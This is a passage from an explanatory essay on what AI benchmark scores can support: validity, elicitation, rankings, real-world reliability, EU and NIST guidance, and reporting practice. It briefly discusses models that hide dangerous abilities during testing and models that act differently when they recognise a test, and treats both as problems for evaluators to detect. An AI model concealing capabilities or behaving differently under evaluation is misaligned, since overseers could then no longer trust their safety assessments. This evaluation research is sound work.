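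The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Konigsberg calls behavioural evidence indispensable, and Friedman and Duede want to combine interpretability with demanding behavioural tests. They differ over which kind of evidence has to support the other. On Borsboom's account of validity, a test measures a construct only if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores, which would give internal evidence a central role. Freiesleben considers this standard too demanding for language models at present, because interpretability has mostly explained narrow things, such as how a model represents Paris or does addition, rather than anything as broad as reasoning.

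It seems most useful to treat internal evidence as another converging operation and ask which rival explanation it would rule out. Researchers discovered the failure of the early truth probes by varying the statements, much as evaluators vary test items. Internal evidence adds most when rival explanations predict the same answers under every condition the evaluator can arrange. For example, a model that can't design a dangerous chemical and one that consistently hides the ability may give identical answers to every prompt. Suppressing an internal pattern linked to hiding could separate them if the ability then appeared. If it didn't appear, the model might lack the ability, or the researchers might have suppressed the wrong pattern. They could check the second possibility by training a model to hide a harmless ability they know it has, then seeing whether the same method brings it back.

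## Which claims a benchmark score can support

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it reported a score of 87% on GPQA as evidence of graduate-level reasoning. Reuel (2025), in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, imagines people reading that score with different questions, such as whether GPQA captures graduate-level reasoning, whether Claude can write a research paper, or whether it can help with high-school homework. Reuel doubts that the score shows graduate-level reasoning, because GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions in only three sciences. The score may still be reasonable evidence that Claude can help with the homework.

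Claims based on a score also differ in kind. Suppose that a model gets 87% on a chemistry benchmark:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Most likely to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| It got 87% on this test | The outputs, the settings and a check of the marking | Marking errors |
| It can answer such questions under some conditions | At least one success that came from the capability | A leaked answer or another shortcut |
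| It cannot answer the questions it got wrong | Failures throughout a wide search over prompts, tools, budgets and training | A condition that nobody tried |
| It is better at chemistry than another model | Results for both models under conditions that suit the comparison, with an estimate of error | Conditions that favour one model |
| It will answer chemists' questions correctly at work | Repeated attempts at similar tasks in a similar setting | A difference between the test and the work |

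Even a claim about this one test can be wrong because of the marking errors and provider faults described earlier. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to try a few items first and investigate if the results are far from published scores.

### One success and many failures

The claim that a model *can* do something means that it succeeds under at least one set of conditions. One success proves this if the capability in question produced it, even if the model later fails. A single correct answer to a four-option question is weak evidence of the capability, because a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. A long program that passes thorough hidden tests is much stronger evidence, because luck almost never produces one.

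One success is weak evidence of how often a model will succeed. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, mention a study in which Phuong and colleagues gave models repeated attempts at the same tasks. The best scores came from outputs the models were unlikely to produce, so the models could do the tasks but would usually fail.

A model *cannot* do something only if it fails under all conditions, and no number of failures can prove that. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 1% of the time with a certain prompt. An evaluator who made 100 attempts would have about a 37% chance of seeing no successes. A user who made 500 attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one. More attempts would help the evaluator estimate the success rate with this prompt, but they wouldn't show how the model would do with a better prompt or a useful tool.

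Occasionally a test's limits are enough to show that a model cannot complete a task. The full solution to the 13-disk Tower of Hanoi, for example, didn't fit within the models' output limit. But a model might write it out with a higher limit, so the claim that it cannot applies only to the conditions of the test.

Evaluators can usually support the narrower claim that a search of a certain extent found no successful attempts. This is more convincing if the same search can find capabilities that the evaluators know are there, such as a harmless one they have trained a model to hide. If it misses those, its failure to find a dangerous capability is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

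The search should also match the abilities and resources of the people who might misuse the model. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes how the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, approaches this. Malicious users differ in their skill with prompts, their knowledge of the subject and their computing resources. A model that is useless to a novice typing into a chat window might be very useful to a chemist who has the computing resources to fine-tune it. A claim that a model cannot help with a task is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who would be using the model and with what resources.

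### From the questions to a broader claim

A claim may also concern something that the benchmark didn't measure. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) proposes starting with the claim and working out what evidence would connect it to the score. It distinguishes constructs from *criteria*, which evaluators can measure directly, such as accuracy on the exercises in a particular textbook. The evidence needed depends on whether the claim is about a construct or a criterion, whether the benchmark measured that same thing, and, if not, whether the link between what was measured and what is claimed depends on a construct.

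They use GPQA as an example. The narrowest claim is that AI systems can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GPQA measures this directly, so the main concerns are whether its questions cover those subjects (*content validity*) and whether the result holds in other settings (*external validity*). Experts wrote the questions and do better on them than non-experts, which suggests that the questions require specialised knowledge. But the selection may leave out some topics, and the GPQA paper didn't compare its results with those from other multiple-choice science tests.

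A broader claim is that AI systems can answer scientific questions in general. This ability is still a criterion, but a different one from GPQA accuracy, so evaluators also need to show that GPQA scores predict it (*criterion validity*), for instance by comparing them with scores on real graduate exams. If GPQA scores predict the ability well enough, evaluators don't need to know what construct explains the prediction.

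The broadest claim is that AI systems have a general ability to reason. This ability is a construct, so evaluators need evidence that GPQA covers the main parts of reasoning, that its scores agree with other tests of reasoning, and that the scores don't mainly reflect memory or knowledge of science. GPQA also tested people who could use Google, which partly separates reasoning from knowledge. However, those people had limited time, which may have made the test harder in ways unrelated to reasoning.

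Salaudeen and colleagues also consider the consequences of acting on a claim. A company that mistakes a high GPQA score for broad reasoning ability might replace workers with software that can't do their jobs. They want stronger evidence, including independent replication, for claims where a mistake could do serious harm, such as those about medical triage, than for claims about puzzle games.

The advantage of this approach is that a benchmark that fails to measure reasoning may still support a narrower claim. But the framework doesn't specify how strong the evidence has to be, and Salaudeen and colleagues describe their own ratings of the GPQA claims as subjective. A benchmark score can also stop predicting other results. If GPQA scores predict exam results for this year's models and developers then train the next ones on GPQA-style questions, GPQA scores may rise much more than exam results,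 so evaluators would have to check the correlation again.

#### What 445 benchmark papers provide

Benchmark papers often lack the evidence that broader claims need. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out papers that didn't fit their criteria. Twenty-nine experts checked the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each paper, an expert answered questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the paper's claims.

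The paper gives more precise figures for its finding that about half of the benchmarks lacked a clear definition. Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as is common with terms like "harmlessness". So about 41% of all the papers gave a widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Of the papers, 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

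Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark authors should define what they want to measure, separate it from other skills the task requires, choose representative items, explain the limits of any data they reuse, prepare for contamination, compare models with statistical methods, analyse the errors, and justify the link between the score and the claim.

The recommendation to use representative items is easy to overlook. People take the AIME mathematics competition without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A benchmark built from AIME problems therefore wouldn't predict how well a model handles similar problems with larger numbers.

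GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, does fairly well by these standards. The GSM8K paper describes giving its own model a calculator, because arithmetic mistakes could hide good reasoning. Bean and colleagues would have built an allowance for arithmetic into the benchmark itself, perhaps by accepting an unevaluated expression such as 17 × 24 as an answer, so that every team's models got the same help. They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics, but that claims about logical reasoning need more explanation.

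The review is good evidence about what benchmark papers report, but weaker evidence about how many benchmarks are bad, since a benchmark can be valid even if its paper never discusses validity. The experts' judgements also varied. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the review covered conference papers, it missed benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some that developers may rely on heavily.

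### Common conditions or the best conditions

To show that one model is better than another, an evaluator has to decide what to keep the same. The International Network recommends always marking every model's outputs by the same criteria. Whether to give every model the same prompt and settings depends on the purpose of the test.

Here is an invented example:

| | Same prompt for both | Best prompt found for each |
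|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 75% |
| Model B | 60% | 80% |

Comparing models with the same prompt measures how well they perform with that prompt, which depends partly on how well it suits each model. If each model instead gets the best prompt found for it, the comparison measures how well an evaluator could get each one to perform, and the scores depend partly on the evaluator's effort. If model A scores higher with the shared prompt and model B scores higher with the best prompts, a company whose software always sends the shared prompt should choose A, while a company with engineers who will adapt the prompt should probably choose B.

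Testing every model under the same conditions is cheaper and easier for other teams to repeat, and nobody can suspect the evaluator of putting more effort into a favoured model. Progress is also easier to follow, because a new model's higher score can't come from a better prompt. But the shared conditions may happen to suit one developer's models, and the effect on scores can be very large, as with GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3.

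Evaluators who test models under their best conditions need to spend the same effort on each model, for example by trying the same number of prompts. They also need to choose the prompt on different items from the ones used for the final score. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 100 questions, and with each prompt the model has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 59% on average. If the evaluator reports that score, the model will appear about nine points better than it is.

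The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests setting aside two to five items for exploration, then using 70% to 80% of the items to tune the prompt and 20% to 30% for the final score. If a benchmark has only 100 items, the final score might be based on 25 of them, which gives a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the number of items matters more.

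#### Why safety assessments usually need the best conditions

An evaluator who underestimates a dangerous capability may help justify releasing a model that people can use to cause serious harm. Malicious users won't limit themselves to the evaluator's standard prompt and can keep improving their methods after release. The AI Security Institute reports research suggesting that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation. If so, a test with a plain prompt may greatly underestimate what skilled users could do with the model.

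A safety assessment doesn't always need the best conditions. To find out whether a model gives dangerous advice to people who ask ordinary questions, the evaluator should test it with ordinary questions. Elicitation can also give the model too much help, for example if the harness contains part of the solution and a malicious user couldn't provide the same help.

### When rankings survive

Much of the criticism of benchmarks is about absolute scores, such as whether 87% means anything outside the test. A defender of benchmarks can reply that researchers often need to know only which of two models is better, and that the models may rank the same way outside the test even if their percentages change.

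The fresh image test sets mentioned earlier, which Recht and colleagues built in 2019 for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, are good evidence for this. On the new ImageNet set, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost exactly the same order. Koyejo concludes in *Compass and certificate* that a benchmark can rank models well even when its scores are a poor measure of their absolute performance.

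The ranking of models stays the same on new items if those items are harder for every model to about the same degree. Suppose model A scores 80% and model B scores 76% on the old items, and both score 12 points lower on the new ones. A still leads, 68% to 64%. But if six of A's original points came from seeing the old items in training, A would drop to 62% and fall behind B.

The evidence is mixed on whether language models keep their rankings when test conditions change. Rankings stayed similar on Mondorf and colleagues' new ConceptARC puzzles. Hua and colleagues also found similar rankings across different prompts for ARC-Challenge when a language model judged the answers. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that rankings changed considerably after models had equal practice on the test task. Koyejo cites 2026 studies that found that close to half of widely used benchmarks no longer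 separate the leading models, and that faults in the tasks can change rankings.

Sühr and colleagues warn that rankings are less stable when models have had different training, and the effect of practice supports this. Rankings are therefore more trustworthy for comparing similarly trained versions of one model than for comparing models from different companies, as most buyers want to do.

Two rankings can also agree closely overall but differ where it matters most. If the top two of 20 models swap places and the rest stay where they are, the rank correlation is still 0.998, where 1 is perfect agreement, but a buyer choosing between those two models would now pick the other one.

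Chance can also affect which model ranks higher. Suppose two models answer the same 448 questions and one gets 13 more right, a lead of about three percentage points. If exactly one model is right on 25 of the questions, split 19 to 6, two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1.5% of the time. If exactly one is right on 65 questions, split 39 to 26, the figure is about 14%. Both cases could produce the same two scores, so an evaluator needs the results for each question to distinguish them.

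Even a reliable ranking can't show that the best model is good enough. Koyejo points out that a research team misled by a benchmark usually loses time and computing power, while wrongly approving a system often harms its users. A company can reduce this risk by running a small pilot. Regulators often can't run one, so they depend more on evidence gathered before the system is in use.

### From the test to everyday use

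To predict what a model will do in use, an evaluator needs to know how consistently the model succeeds and whether the test resembles the work. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes research on 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers ran each task five times and also varied the wording, the format of the data and the reliability of the software around the model.

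The models often coped well with technical failures, such as a service that didn't respond, but they could fail when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. Between early 2024 and late 2025, new models became steadily more accurate, but an overall measure of their reliability improved only slightly. That measure combined how consistent the models were, how well they coped with changes and how well they predicted their own failures.

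Some of the apparent unreliability came from the benchmark. In a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the answer key marked some correct answers wrong, so models with high confidence in those answers looked overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks they had verified, almost all the models predicted their own success more accurately. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and they used a limited set of benchmarks, so the results may not apply to other kinds of work or to newer models.

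How reliable a model needs to be depends on whether someone checks its work. If it drafts 1,000 replies a day and 90% are right, a person who reads every draft may catch most of the 100 mistakes. If the software sends the replies automatically, all 100 reach customers. Some mistakes are also more serious than others, since an incorrect refund costs money while a badly formatted reply is a nuisance. In the customer-service tasks, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation of the rules the researchers had set. They found this by examining full records of the models' work, because the accuracy scores didn't distinguish between types of error.

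Even when a benchmark closely matches the work, a model that recognises it is being tested might behave differently with real customers. Evidence from a pilot or from monitoring after release is therefore still valuable.

### What official guidance asks for

In the European Union, benchmark scores can have legal consequences. Salaudeen and colleagues note that the EU AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and that developers of models that pose this risk have additional obligations. To help developers meet these obligations, the European Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary. ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show compliance in other ways, and that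 the Commission was due to begin enforcing the rules behind the Code in August 2026.

The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the Code must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. Examples include fine-tuning the model, changing its prompts, and giving it more computation or better tools. The methods should minimise the risk of underestimating the model or being deceived by it, and should match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way developers expect it to be used. According to the International Network, the Code also requires evaluations to be reproducible and to show that their results are valid within the test and outside it.

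Developers will often need more than one test to match both misuse and expected use, because a skilled attacker and an ordinary customer work under very different conditions. The "state of the art" standard also doesn't specify when a search has gone far enough. It sensibly rises as methods improve, but a developer could meet it and still miss the condition that matters.

In the United States, NIST released a draft of its voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing and running a benchmark, and analysing and reporting the results. According to the Princeton University researchers, NIST asks evaluators to define their objectives, document the test settings and qualify their claims. It also suggests that they consider publishing results for individual items, and describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice.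 The researchers want NIST to go further and treat reliability as an objective alongside capability. In July, NIST released draft guidance and templates for public documentation about AI.

The UK AI Security Institute developed its elicitation protocol for its own teams. Researchers set a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They check that the model can use its tools properly, fix obvious failures and try prompting methods that might improve its performance. They also record attempts that didn't help, so that others don't repeat them. The records also help readers, because "we found no dangerous capability" is much more informative when readers can see what the evaluators tried.

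The International Network similarly asks evaluators to record the settings they tried and discarded, and to report any signs that the model recognised the test. It also recommends *preregistration*, in which evaluators document and approve the experiments and a draft of the report before testing the model. This makes it harder to choose the most favourable analysis afterwards.

### What to report with a score

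Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, distinguish details that identify the system, such as its version, from the conditions under which it operated, such as its tools and computing budget. Readers need both, along with details of the items and the marking. A reported score should state:

- the exact model version, the company that served it, and whether its safeguards were on
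- the version of the benchmark, the number of items, any items left out, and what the evaluator knows about the model's exposure to them
- the full prompt, including worked examples and the required answer format
- the number of attempts at each item, whether the model received feedback between them, and how the evaluator combined the results
- the harness, including its memory, tools and internet access
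- the reasoning effort and the limits on output, time and cost, with the number of attempts that reached a limit
- the scoring rule, its treatment of refusals, partial answers and cheating, and how often an automatic marker disagreed with people
- how the evaluator chose the prompt and settings, on which items, and whether each model in a comparison got the same effort
- the margin of error, and whether it covers only repeated runs or also different items and prompts
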